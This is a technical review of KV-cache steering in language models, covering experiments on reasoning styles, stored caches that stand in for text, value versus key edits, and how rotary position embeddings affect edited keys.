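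### A larger model, reasoning styles and running cost

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, without an activation steering baseline.

| Benchmark | No intervention | Reasoning prompt | Cache steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 93.00 | 92.91 | 93.52 | 93.17 |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.40 | 44.95 | 44.95 | 47.98 |
| Part of MATH | 66.22 | 62.68 | 73.63 | 64.95 |

The gain of 7.4 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, was larger than any in the smaller models. Belitsky and colleagues think bigger models benefit more because they can use the extra reasoning. That fits the results for SmolLM2, but the evidence includes only one large model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the gain amounts to nine more correct answers. Oddly, adding the reasoning prompt lowered accuracy on MATH to slightly below its level without any intervention.

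In another experiment, the researchers used cache steering to choose the form of the reasoning. They wrote explanations of 20 ARC questions in five styles, made one vector for each style, and applied each vector to SmolLM2 on 20 new questions. The answers had the intended structure in 95% of cases for numbered steps, 95% for chains of "if" and "therefore", 90% for analogies, 35% for a stated strategy followed by a solution, and 15% for deductions with labels in square brackets.

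Steering transferred the form of the reasoning better than its content. When asked what would happen if a meteorite made a planet spin faster, the model steered towards analogies wrote that planets with higher rotation rates, like Earth, tend to have more massive cores, although the question was about the length of the planet's day.

Cache steering adds almost nothing to the time per token. On an Nvidia H100 processor, the model took about 10 milliseconds per token both with cache steering and without any intervention, and about 15 with activation steering. Adding one vector takes very little arithmetic compared with running a layer, so most of activation steering's extra time probably comes from how the steering software interrupts the model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out a similar advantage of rescaling cached values. The extra computation doesn't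 grow with the length of the answer, whereas edits to attention scores must be repeated at every step. Total time can still rise if steered answers are longer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 58% more tokens on ARC-Challenge with cache steering, so at the same speed its answers would take about 58% longer to write.

### Whether one edit avoids build-up

Belitsky and colleagues argue that activation steering is hard to tune because its effects build up across layers and from token to token. They expect a cache edit to avoid this because the model never recomputes the edited entry.

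The effect of steering builds up from token to token through the cache. Suppose someone adds a vector at layer 15 to every token of an answer. From layer 16 upwards, the model computes each token's keys and values from the altered residual stream and stores them. The next token attends to these altered entries and also has the vector added to its own stream. The entries stay altered after the steering is switched off, until someone deletes or recomputes them.

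For example, if a prompt has 100 unsteered tokens and a head in layer 16 spreads its attention evenly, half of that attention falls on altered entries after 100 steered tokens, and 90% does after 900. If steering shifts every altered value by the same vector, the head's output shifts by 0.5 and then 0.9 times that vector. In this simple case, the shift can never exceed the full vector, because the head's output is a weighted average of the values.

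Higher layers can add to the shift, but only a limited number of times. An altered value in layer 16 changes what later tokens receive from that layer, and therefore their entries in layer 17 and above, but it can't change another entry in layer 16. Generated text is the only route without such a limit, because every word the model writes goes back in at the first layer. If steering makes the model repeat a phrase, the repetition becomes part of the input and makes further repetition more likely.

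A single edited cache entry starts with a much smaller share of the attention. If a head spread its attention evenly, one edited entry among 100 would get 1% of the weight, falling to 0.1% after a 900-token answer. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly and may favour the edited token, but its small share could explain why value strengths as high as 10 were useful.

The edit may matter most for the first few words. On one science question, Llama 3.2 1B normally opened by naming the correct option, while the steered model opened with "To understand why". An explanation naturally follows such an opening, even without the edit. Restoring the original cache entry after ten tokens would show how much the rest of the answer depends on the edit.

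The effect of a single edit can still build up, because new tokens read an edited entry in every layer. In the style experiment, about half of the answers that should have stated a strategy repeated "Strategy:" in a loop. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that the edit was too strong, which is the problem they hoped to avoid.

An earlier version of the paper, *KV Cache Steering for Inducing Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025), gave another reason to expect stability: cache steering does not change queries. Changing queries can make a model lose track of its input. In support of this concern, Luo and colleagues found that ordinary steering moved attention away from the few tokens that normally receive most of it, more so at higher strengths. But cache steering also changes the queries of new tokens indirectly, in every layer after the first.

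### Steering fewer tokens

How much the effects of repeated steering build up seems to depend on how often the model is steered. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3 1.7B in the opposite direction from Belitsky and colleagues, to stop it from repeatedly checking its work. The added vector was as large as the activation itself, but Vitenko added it only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning. On GSM8K, this cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

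To measure what these edits left in the cache, Vitenko took 789 steered answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran the same text through the model with and without steering. The median token directly after a steered paragraph break was 793 times as likely with steering as without it. Steering could affect the other 99% of tokens only through the cache, and their median ratio was 1.00. Only 30 of these tokens became more than ten times as likely.

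So even large edits have little lasting effect when they are rare. The test can't show what happens when every token is steered, and because the text was fixed, it also excludes effects that build up through the words the model generates.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared frequent and rare steering more directly. They trained vectors to make a model mention a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They applied one kind of vector at every token of the prompt and answer, and the other at only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The second kind affects the answer only through the cache and the first predicted token. The table gives accuracy on a shortened version of GSM8K while the models were steered towards unrelated concepts.

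| Model | No steering | Every token | Four prompt tokens | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0 | 8.6 | 68.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0 | 6.6 | 78.2 | 93.4 |

Steering only four tokens did far less damage, which supports the case for editing once. In the two Gemma models, this may be partly because the steering was weaker. On these long prompts, their overall steering scores, which combine ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency, were lower with four steered tokens than with all of them. Weaker steering is a less likely explanation in Qwen, where the score was higher with four tokens (1.04 out of 2, against 0.75).

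Unlike Belitsky and colleagues, Bao and colleagues changed the residual stream at one layer, so the effect on the four tokens still passed through all the later layers. Their results therefore suggest that repetition over many tokens causes much of the harm, and that build-up through the layers at only a few tokens is less harmful.

### Twenty turns of conversation

If altered cache entries build up, the effect should be clearest in long conversations. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B towards five concepts, including islands and pharmaceutical regulation, over 20 turns (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 2026). They kept the cache from turn to turn, so the altered keys and values from each steered reply were still there when the model generated the next one. They ran 30 conversations per method, with replies of up to 300 tokens.

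One method was contrastive addition, the usual difference of means. The paper's own method starts from the difference between the average activation for the target concept and the average over all concepts. It then keeps only the directions in which the target's activations vary more than those of other concepts, to remove incidental differences in topic or style. Both methods add a fixed direction at one layer. A third method was a system prompt instructing the model to include the concept in its replies.

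An AI judge rated each reply for the concept and for fluency. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, averaged over the first three and the last three turns.

| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Contrastive subspace | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

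Contrastive addition failed because the model fell into loops of repeated text, although the concept appeared about as often at the end as at the start. The system prompt also failed, since the concept gradually dropped out of the replies even though they stayed fluent.

Steering every token does not always cause collapse, since the subspace method also left altered entries in the cache throughout and did not collapse. The direction of the vector clearly matters. Strength may matter too, because the researchers chose it for each method using only the first turn. Contrastive addition was already producing many broken replies on that turn, and it might have kept working for longer at a lower strength.

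Xenos and colleagues link the decline to the persistent cache, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the altered entries from that of the text. By the tenth turn, the conversation contained repetitive replies that the model could imitate even with an unaltered cache. They could test this by recomputing the keys and values of earlier turns from the same text without steering, then continuing the conversation.

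None of these methods edits the cache only once, so the test provides little evidence of how well Belitsky and colleagues' method would work over a long conversation. A single edited entry might behave more like the system prompt, which also sits at the start of the conversation and gets a smaller share of attention as later tokens accumulate. The steered behaviour would then fade while the replies stayed fluent. But the edited entry holds keys or values that perhaps no prompt could produce, so it may behave differently. Belitsky and colleagues tested it only on single answers.

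## Steering cached values, and the failure with cached keys

Belitsky and colleagues set the key strength to zero for nearly all their main results. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) also settled on editing only values, because editing the keys as well made most of the model's answers incoherent. Pustovit proves that an unedited cache can replace the text it came from without changing the model's answers, then uses examples to edit cached values and change a model's coding style. No text could have produced the edited cache, yet it changed the style less than putting the same examples in the prompt.

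### Replacing a text with its cache

Many programs use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant ones into the prompt. The model must process those documents again for every question. Pustovit instead runs the model over a set of facts once, saves the KV cache, and loads it before each question.

Call the facts *F*, with a length of *T* tokens, and the question *q*. Pustovit proves that at every layer $\ell$:

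$$KV^{(\ell)}_{F}=KV^{(\ell)}_{F\circ q}[1:T]$$

The left side is the keys and values that the model computes from the facts alone. The right side is the first *T* entries that it computes from the facts and the question together.

The proof is by induction over the layers. The first layer's input for each token depends only on the token and its position, which are the same in both cases. Suppose the inputs to some layer are the same for all *T* tokens of the facts. The causal mask lets each of these tokens attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which also belong to the facts, so the layer computes the same keys, values and outputs for them in both cases. Its outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the same holds for every layer. The model therefore processes the question with the same cache in both cases, and it gives the same answer if it always picks the most likely token.

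In a Hugging Face forum thread, *KV Graft Steering*, the poster made up an operation called "zorp", which multiplies two numbers and adds twice the first, and asked a small Qwen2.5 model to compute zorp for 9 and 4. Without the definition, the model invented a problem about areas and answered 60. With the definition in the prompt, it correctly answered 54. It wrote out the same solution when given only the definition's cache before the question.

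Pustovit compared stored caches with ordinary prompts on 700 questions, using Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found no divergence, so the true failure rate is probably below about 0.4%. *Smarter and Cheaper at Once* (2026) reports an even closer match on 50 samples. With the software set to run deterministically, a restored cache gave the same next-token scores, down to the last bit, as processing the text again.

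When answering took five searches, a stored cache saved up to 95% of the prompt tokens. The model doesn't have to process those tokens again, but it still attends to every cached entry. The cache takes far more storage than the text. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and each key or value has 128 entries, so at two bytes per number the cache takes 144 KiB per token. Pustovit tested a single cache of 8,434 tokens containing 1,000 invented facts, and the model answered every question correctly. At 144 KiB per token, that cache would take about 1.2 GB, while the text would fit in a few dozen kilobytes. A cache also works only with the model that computed it.

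### How a test can create a false difference

The proof requires both versions to contain exactly the same tokens. If someone caches the facts as bare text and then adds a question inside the model's chat template, the facts are outside any turn, whereas an ordinary prompt would usually put them inside the user's turn.

Pustovit found that getting the chat template wrong lowers accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points. When knowledge supplied as a cache is compared with the same knowledge supplied as text, a template mistake in only one version makes the other seem to work better. Pustovit suspects that such a mistake explains earlier claims that cached knowledge works better than the same knowledge in a prompt. Formatting the whole conversation first, then splitting its tokens in two and caching the first part, avoids the problem.

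Splitting a text can change its tokens even without a chat template. *KV Graft Steering* also cached an instruction to list the items in a scene, followed by a sentence about a man finding a box of letters. The model wrote a list in all three runs with the cached instruction, but in only one of three with the instruction in the prompt. Someone else found that the combined text had 60 tokens, while the two parts had 62 when tokenised separately. The extra tokens came from a space at the end of the instruction, and moving it to the start of the sentence brought the total back to 60.

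When the tokens matched, the cached instruction and an ordinary cached prompt gave identical outputs in all four 400-token runs. A third version of the program, which reprocessed the whole text for every new token, diverged from them after 19 to 135 tokens. The poster's comparison used this slower method for the visible instruction, so it differed from the cached version in two ways unrelated to hiding the instruction.

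Recomputing the text can change the output because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and cached and uncached programs add them in different orders. When the outputs in the forum test first differed, both versions still had the same most likely token, but the small difference in probabilities was enough for random sampling to pick different tokens. From then on, the two versions were continuing different texts.

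In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared cached generation with full recomputation on 700 maths problems, using three models, three ways of choosing tokens and five random seeds. With 16-bit numbers, all 31,500 pairs of outputs differed. In a shorter test on 600 problems per model, the two methods chose different tokens about 1% of the time with 16-bit numbers and never with 32-bit numbers.

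Rounding probably doesn't explain all of the divergence in the main test. Early in the answer, the two sets of activations in Mistral 7B were already almost at right angles in the first layer, although the measured rounding error was only about 0.036%. The two runs may have been processing different tokens by then. The cached version gave more correct answers in eight of the nine combinations of model and sampling method, but this doesn't show that caching improves reasoning. Accuracy never exceeded 6.6%, partly because the program cut answers off at 128 tokens.

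These differences needn't affect the comparison between a stored cache and a prompt, because the model can generate with a cache in both cases. But if an edited cache outperforms text, researchers should check whether an unedited cache does too before crediting the edit.

### Hiding an entry and deleting its text

Hiding some of a cache's entries can leave a cache that no longer matches any text. Suppose a text says that Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created Abe Sapien, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later update changes the creator to Andrew Stanton. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, tested two ways to remove the outdated record in 600 cases like this. They either hid its cache entries or hid them and recomputed all later entries. Every token kept its position.

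| Qwen3-32B, correct answers | Old entries hidden | Later entries also recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the current facts | 84.2% | 95.7% |
| Questions about the earlier facts | 82.3% | 44.8% |

The model had computed the later entries while it could still attend to the old record, so they retained some information about it. This information helped the model answer questions about the past but interfered with its answers about the present. A developer who wants to remove a fact from a stored cache may therefore have to recompute every entry after it.

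### Steering with cached values

To change a model's style, Pustovit takes the cached values from contrasting examples of good and bad code and adds their difference to the values in another cache. The keys stay as they were:

$$V'=V_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(V_{\text{good}}-V_{\text{bad}}),\qquad K'=K_{\text{base}}$$

Here α is the steering strength. If the good and bad examples give (3, 2) and (1, 2), the difference is (2, 0). At strength 2, steering adds (4, 0), so a cached value of (4, 1) becomes (8, 1). A new token that gives this entry half of its attention receives an extra (2, 0) from it.

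Pustovit tested the method on 15 coding tasks, scoring the style of the code. The table gives the average scores.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| Steered values | 1.93 (strength 2) | 2.47 (strength 1.5) |
| The same examples as text | 3.67 | 3.80 |

At strength 3, Qwen's output collapsed. Steering raised Qwen's score by 1.33 and text raised it by 3.07, so steering achieved 43% of the gain from text. The figure for Llama is also 43%. Pustovit says steering reached about half the effect of text, which is roughly the ratio between Qwen's scores, but that ratio doesn't account for the models scoring above zero without any steering.

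Fifteen tasks is a small sample, and a few of them could account for most of Llama's one-point average gain (15 points in total). The best strength also differed between the models, so a developer would have to tune it on tasks like their own. The score measures coding style, and good style doesn't guarantee that a program works. Pustovit acknowledges that the method might not carry over to tone or factual accuracy.

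Nearly all of the effect came from the middle third of the layers, about 12 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. The steering vectors of Panickssery and colleagues also worked best in the middle third of Llama 2's layers.

Other evidence suggests that values are a good place to steer. Torop and colleagues tested how well simple classifiers could tell apart texts with and without behaviours such as power-seeking. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the classifiers did well on values in more attention heads than they did on outputs. Steering queries, values or both gave the best result in 13 of their 16 experiments. However, they added their vectors at every token and only in the heads that separated the texts best. Pustovit edits stored values once, so that edit may have a weaker effect.

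Pustovit also added two independent steering directions at once, and their effects combined. The directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about zero, as we would expect of almost any two unrelated vectors this long. Two random vectors with 1,024 entries, the number in all of one token's values at one layer, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Being at right angles also doesn't guarantee that two vectors won't interfere, because they can still do so once later layers process them together.

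### The cost in factual recall

A developer might want a cache to both supply facts and set a style. Pustovit tested this with Qwen3-8B on 200 factual questions, loading the facts as a cache and steering the cached values.

| Steering strength | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% |
| 0.7 | 73.0% |
| 1.0 | 67.0% |
| 1.5 | 55.0% |
| 2.0 | 40.5% |

Recall didn't fall at strengths up to 0.7, where Pustovit could still measure an effect on style. But the gain on the coding tasks came at strength 2, where the model lost 64 of its 145 correct answers. If the effect on coding style grows in proportion to strength, a strength of 0.7 would raise Qwen's score by only about 0.5 points, compared with 3.07 for examples in the prompt. Pustovit didn't have to choose between facts and style in the coding tests, so we can't tell from these two results how good the best compromise would be.

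A plausible explanation for the loss is that steering changes the values at a fact's position, which carry the fact's content to later tokens. In the example above, the first number rose from 4 to 8. If that number also helped to identify a city or a date, the model would receive the wrong information, even though its attention went to the right token. Pustovit concludes that the directions for facts and style overlap somewhat, despite their low cosine similarity.

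Steering only some of the entries might reduce the damage. For example, the cache could hold a neutral passage as well as the facts, and the edit could change only that passage's values. Belitsky and colleagues edited a single token at the end of the prompt, which avoids changing the values of the facts directly. Their tests didn't measure recall of facts from a stored text, so we don't know whether a partial edit would work better.

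### When the keys change too

Pustovit also applied the edit to keys and values together. At strength 1, only 27% of the outputs were coherent, which would be 4 of the 15 tasks. Editing values alone had improved the scores at higher strengths, so editing the keys probably caused the damage. Pustovit blames rotary position embeddings, which rotate keys but not values, and leaves open whether editing keys would work in a model without them.

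Even without rotation, the same strength should have a less predictable effect on keys than on values. If the attention weights stay fixed, doubling a value edit doubles the change in a head's output. A key edit acts through softmax, so if one edit multiplies a token's weight relative to the unedited tokens by 7.4, doubling the edit multiplies it by about 55. A few tokens can then receive nearly all of the attention, and the model can lose information from the rest of the prompt.

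Qwen3 also normalises each key, which could contribute to the failure. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says this step makes training more stable. Normalisation gives each head's key a fixed length before a learned rescaling of its entries. If we ignore the rescaling and suppose that every key has length 5, (3, 4) is a possible key. Adding (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which has length 10 and doubles the score with every query. The model never computes such a key itself, but a cache edit comes after the normalisation, so nothing corrects the length. Llama 3.1 doesn't normalise its keys in this way, so comparing key edits of the same relative size in the two models would show how much normalisation contributes.

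The failure also depends on how the key edit varies between positions. Torop and colleagues proved that adding the same vector to every key a token can attend to doesn't change that token's attention weights. When the edit is made to a stored cache, the new tokens' keys don't receive the addition, so the edit can shift attention between the stored text and the new text, but it doesn't change the relative weights within the stored text. An edit that varies between positions can disrupt those relative weights too. Recording the attention weights before and after the edit would show which of these happened.

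The result applies to a large edit spread over a cache, and smaller changes to keys aren't always harmful. Belitsky and colleagues made small edits to one token's key without ruining the model's answers. Edits to values aren't always safe either. Zhou and colleagues tried to remove outdated facts by setting keys, values or both to zero, and no version worked in all nine models. In at least one model, each version either failed to make the new fact more likely relative to the old one or did too much damage to other answers, though zeroing a vector is very different from adding a steering direction.

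### Whether a text could produce the edited cache

Pustovit describes value steering as something that inserting text can't do. For the state of the cache, we can check this more directly than with the general theorem about steered activations. At each layer, the model computes a token's key and value from the same activation *x*, by multiplying it by two learned matrices:

$$k=W_Kx,\qquad v=W_Vx$$

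This leaves out the rotation and any normalisation of the key. To change the value by Δ without changing the key, we would need to add a vector *u* to the activation such that:

$$W_Ku=0,\qquad W_Vu=\Delta$$

In some models, editing only the cached values creates key-value pairs that no activation could produce. If the keys of all heads together have as many entries as the activation, $W_K$ is a square matrix, and almost every square matrix has an inverse. The key then determines the activation, and therefore the value. For example, if the activation is a single number, the key is twice that number and the value is three times it, then a key of 4 can only go with a value of 6. *Slim attention* (Graef and Wasielewski, 2025) uses this fact to halve the cache in models such as CodeLlama 7B and Phi-3 Mini, by storing only the keys and computing the values from them when needed.

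In the models that Pustovit tested, an activation has more entries than the token's keys and values at one layer combined. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B both have activations with 4,096 entries but only eight key-value heads of 128 entries each, so a token has 1,024 key entries and 1,024 value entries per layer. Fixing the keys and choosing the values therefore places 2,048 conditions on 4,096 entries, which normally leaves many solutions. To see how a value can change while its key stays fixed, suppose the key is the activation's first number and the value is the sum of its two numbers. The activation (2, 1) gives a key of 2 and a value of 3. Changing the activation to (2, 3) raises the value to 5 and leaves the key at 2.

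Even in these models, steering strength has a limit. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before it computes keys and values, so the values it computes can't exceed a certain size. A strong enough edit creates a value that no activation could produce.

A text would also have to match the edited cache in every layer, and the first layer rules this out. In models that encode position only by rotation, first-layer values depend only on each token's embedding, and first-layer keys depend only on the embedding and the token's position. Graef (2024), in *Transformer tricks*, points out that a developer can therefore compute both for the whole vocabulary in advance, apart from the rotation. If the first-layer keys haven't changed, we can look up which token each one came from, and that token determines the value. Two tokens could share a key and still have different values,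 but this is very unlikely with 1,024 numbers per key, and a program could check the whole vocabulary.

So the unchanged first-layer keys uniquely identify the original text, token by token, and running the model on that text gives the original values. Unlike the theorem of Mishra and colleagues, this argument doesn't depend on how training chose the weights or on exact real numbers. Running the program in different ways can still produce small rounding differences in the values, but a steering edit large enough to change behaviour would normally be much bigger.

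The argument is about whether text can reproduce a cache exactly, so it doesn't establish whether text can produce the same behaviour. In Pustovit's coding tests, a cache that no text could produce had less effect than an ordinary cache computed from the same examples. One likely reason is that the ordinary cache includes the examples' own keys, while new tokens can reach the edited values only through keys computed from another text. The comparison covers one kind of edit and one kind of behaviour, so a different cache that no text could produce might still have an effect that text can't. For coding style, developers would do better to put the examples in the prompt, or to store the examples' cache unedited and load it before each task.

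## What rotary position embeddings do to an edited key

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) distort a key edit that moves from one position to another. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit writes that key edits fail because "adding rotated vectors from different positions produces garbage". But RoPE alone doesn't explain the failure, because the rotation makes no difference when an edit stays at the position it came from. Keys also affect the output through softmax, which could make them fragile even in a model without rotation.

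### Turning keys by their position

The attention formula by itself takes no account of word order, because a key gets the same score wherever its token stands. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced RoPE to change this. The model splits each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It then turns the point around the origin by an angle that grows with the token's position. For pair number *m* at position *t*:

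$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1'\\x_2'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos t\theta_m&-\sin t\theta_m\\ \sin t\theta_m&\cos t\theta_m\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \theta_m=10000^{-2m/d}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in the key, and 10,000 is the base given in *InfoFlow KV* (2026). A key with 128 entries has 64 pairs, numbered from 0 to 63. Pair 0 rotates by one radian per token and completes a full circle after about 6 tokens, while pair 63 rotates by about 0.0001 radians per token and takes about 54,000 tokens.

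Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys but not values. This difference shows in trained models. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) measured the length of each pair of dimensions in Gemma 7B and found patterns across the frequencies in queries and keys, but no clear pattern in values.

Although each key turns by its absolute position, the attention score depends only on the distance between the query and the key. Write $R_t$ for all the turns at position *t* together. Turns add up, so $R_aR_b=R_{a+b}$, and transposing a rotation reverses it, so $R_t^{\top}=R_{-t}$. For a query *q* at position *t* and a key *k* at position *i*, this gives:

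$$(R_tq)^{\top}(R_ik)=q^{\top}R_t^{\top}R_ik=q^{\top}R_{i-t}\,k$$

Suppose the query and the key are both (1, 0) in the fastest pair, with the query at position 10 and the key at position 7. The model rotates the query to (−0.84, −0.54) and the key to (0.75, 0.66). Their dot product is −0.99, the cosine of 3 radians. At positions 110 and 107, both vectors would point in other directions, but their dot product would still be −0.99.

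*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to explain why models get stuck repeating a phrase. Each repetition produces nearly the same queries and keys at the same distances, so the attention weights barely change from one repetition to the next.

### When an edit moves

Let δ be the difference between two keys before rotation, such as one from a good example and one from a bad example. If both keys come from position *i*, the cache contains $R_i\delta$ instead of δ. Adding this to the key at position *j* gives:

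$$R_jk+R_i\delta=R_j\left(k+R_{i-j}\,\delta\right)$$

So the key at *j* receives the edit rotated by the angle for *i* − *j*. The table shows the effect in a head with 64 pairs and base 10,000. The middle three columns give the cosine similarity between the intended edit and the rotated one, where 1 means no change and −1 means a complete reversal. The values for the whole edit hold if the edit is equally large in every pair.

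| Offset in tokens | Fastest pair | Slowest pair | Whole edit | Pairs turned by more than half a radian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 53 |

An offset of three tokens nearly reverses the edit in the fastest pair and leaves the slowest one almost unchanged. At an offset of 100, the fastest pair has made almost 16 full turns and happens to end up near its starting angle, so the damage to a single fast pair depends mostly on where its rotation happens to stop. A larger base slows most pairs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a base of one million for some of that model's layers. With 64 pairs, this base would lower the counts in the last column to 9, 25 and 36.

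"Garbage" may still be too strong a word. A query at position *t* gives the misplaced edit the following score, before the division by √*d*:

$$(R_tq)^{\top}R_i\delta=q^{\top}R_{i-t}\,\delta$$

The position *j* has dropped out, so the edit changes the score of the key at *j* by exactly as much as it would have at *i*. If *i* and *j* are a few tokens apart, the edit acts at a slightly different distance, and the same content appears at many distances in ordinary text. Larger offsets can produce distances that the causal mask rules out in training, so the model was never trained to handle them. For example, if someone takes a difference at position 500 and adds it at position 20, its score for a query at position 30 is that of something 470 tokens in the future.

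Averaging causes a different problem, which is that it shrinks the fast pairs much more than the slow ones. Suppose 20 neighbouring tokens have the same δ, and a researcher averages their rotated differences into one steering vector. In the fastest pair, the 20 copies point in all directions, so their average keeps about 6% of the original length, while the slowest pair keeps nearly its full length. The vector therefore loses most of what distinguishes one position from the next. Gemma 7B has a head that makes each token attend to the one just before it. A head like this depends on the fast pairs, because the slow ones hardly change from one token to the next.

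### When an edit stays in place

Now suppose that the good key, the bad key and the key to be edited all have the same position *i*. With steering strength α, the edited key is:

$$R_ik+\alpha\left(R_ik_{\text{good}}-R_ik_{\text{bad}}\right)=R_i\left(k+\alpha\,(k_{\text{good}}-k_{\text{bad}})\right)$$

The rotation factors out, so the edited key is the one the model would have stored if the edit had come before the rotation.

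Whether this case applies to the failed experiment depends on how the program lined up the three caches. Pustovit's formula has no position index. The simplest reading is that the program adds and subtracts entries for tokens at the same place in each cache, first with first and so on. In that case all the positions match, and RoPE can't be the reason coherence fell to 27%.

Entry-by-entry subtraction can also misalign the two examples in a pair. Pustovit kept the structure and variable names the same within each pair, but the good examples check for errors and the bad ones don't, so the good code has extra tokens. After the first extra token, the program would be subtracting the entries of unrelated words. This should spoil values as well as keys, but the value edits still improved the code.

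Someone could instead match tokens by content, pairing a variable name in the good code with the same name in the bad code. The paired tokens then have different positions, which causes a problem only for keys. *CarrierKV* (2026), a chip design that stores keys in 4 bits per number, reports that before rotation every key in a head contains the same constant vector. In four models, this vector made up 61% to 73% of the keys' squared length. Subtracting one key from the other cancels the constant when both have the same position. But if their positions differ by three tokens, rotation has turned the constant by different amounts in the two keys, so it doesn't cancel. In the pair of dimensions that rotates fastest, the leftover is almost twice as long as the constant's part in that pair.

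If the constant were equally large in all 64 pairs, the leftover would contain about 37% of the constant's energy, or roughly a quarter of a whole key's energy. The "difference between good and bad code" would then be largely a position offset, and adding it could well break a model. So RoPE could have caused the failure, but only if the experiment mixed positions.

### How attention reacts to a changed key

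The rival explanation is that key edits act through softmax, whatever their position. Suppose a token has weight *w*, and a key edit raises its score by *s*. Its new weight is:

$$w'=\frac{we^{s}}{1-w+we^{s}}$$

If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each token receives 0.1%. An edit that raises one token's score by 4 increases its share to about 5%, and doubling that edit increases it to 75%. By contrast, when a token receives 0.1% of the attention, an edit to its value changes the head's output by 0.1% of the edit, and doubling the edit only doubles that change.

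*D-Quant* (2026) appeals to this exponential to explain why compression errors do more harm in keys than in values, and reserves more storage for keys. But the exponential needs some qualification. *FAD-KV* (2026) proves a limit on how far errors in a cache can move one head's output:

$$\lVert\hat o-o\rVert\le\frac{2\hat VQ}{\sqrt d}\,E_k+E_v$$

*Q* and $\hat V$ are upper limits on the lengths of the query and of the altered values, and $E_k$ and $E_v$ are the largest errors in any key and any value. The bound on the output error grows linearly with $E_k$ and has no exponential term. Errors in the keys can still affect the output much more than errors in the values, because the query multiplies them. In an invented example where *Q* is 16, $\hat V$ is 3 and each key has 64 entries, an error of 0.1 in the keys could move the output by up to 1.2, while the same error in the values could move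 it by at most 0.1.

After a key edit of any size, the head's output is also still an average of the stored values. A bad key edit therefore makes the head attend to the wrong tokens, but it can't push the output beyond the cached values. A value edit can, and value edits do eventually break models as their strength increases. In Pustovit's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, all the outputs were still valid code at strength 3, but only 27% were at strength 7. Editing keys and values together did the same damage at strength 1, so the two kinds of edit may differ more in how strong they can be before the model breaks than in whether they work.

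*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) points to the narrow margins by which the right keys outscore others as the main reason models fail when they receive another cache in place of their own. If the right token leads the runner-up by 0.5 in score, it gets about 1.6 times as much attention. An edit that raises the runner-up's score by 1 reverses this ratio, although both keys may look almost the same as before. The paper also calculates that sharing one cached entry among six query heads raises the sensitivity to errors by a factor of about 3.5, but considers this far too little to explain the failures.

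The most direct evidence for this view comes from *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026). Destroying 13 of 256 coordinates in the values did no harm. The same damage to the keys was fatal, even though it left the cache closer to the original by cosine similarity. Misplaced rotations can't explain this result, because destroying a coordinate doesn't move anything between positions.

The result doesn't completely rule out RoPE as a cause. Because of the rotation, the constant in the keys makes a head favour some distances over others, and damage to a few large coordinates could remove this preference. Losing coordinates is also different from adding a steering vector. The result makes it likely that keys would be more sensitive to edits even if none were misplaced, but it doesn't show how much of Pustovit's failure came from softmax.

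### Experiments that would separate the causes

The simplest missing control is to repeat Pustovit's edit on keys before rotation. Coherence that stayed near 27% would rule out rotation as the cause, but if it recovered, the original edit must have mixed positions. The test needs no special cache, because the rotation of a sum is the sum of the rotations. The unrotated difference δ can be rotated to position *j* and added to the key already there.

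A second test could use a model without RoPE. *KVBoost* (Unnikrishnan, 2026) lists GPT-2 and MPT among the models that don't use it. GPT-2's keys still contain some information about position because of its position vectors. MPT is the cleaner choice because it lowers the scores of distant tokens directly and doesn't change the keys. If a key edit of the same relative size also broke MPT, rotation wouldn't be needed to explain the failure.

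Pustovit compared editing values alone with editing keys and values together, so the harm could also depend on editing both at once. Editing keys alone would show whether it does. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) made this three-way comparison for a different purpose. In two small Qwen2.5 models, it replaced the keys, the values or both in short spans of the cache with those from a second prompt, keeping the rest of the cache and the current token's query the same. The sweep covered 5,120 replacements, so running all three versions of a steering edit should be feasible.

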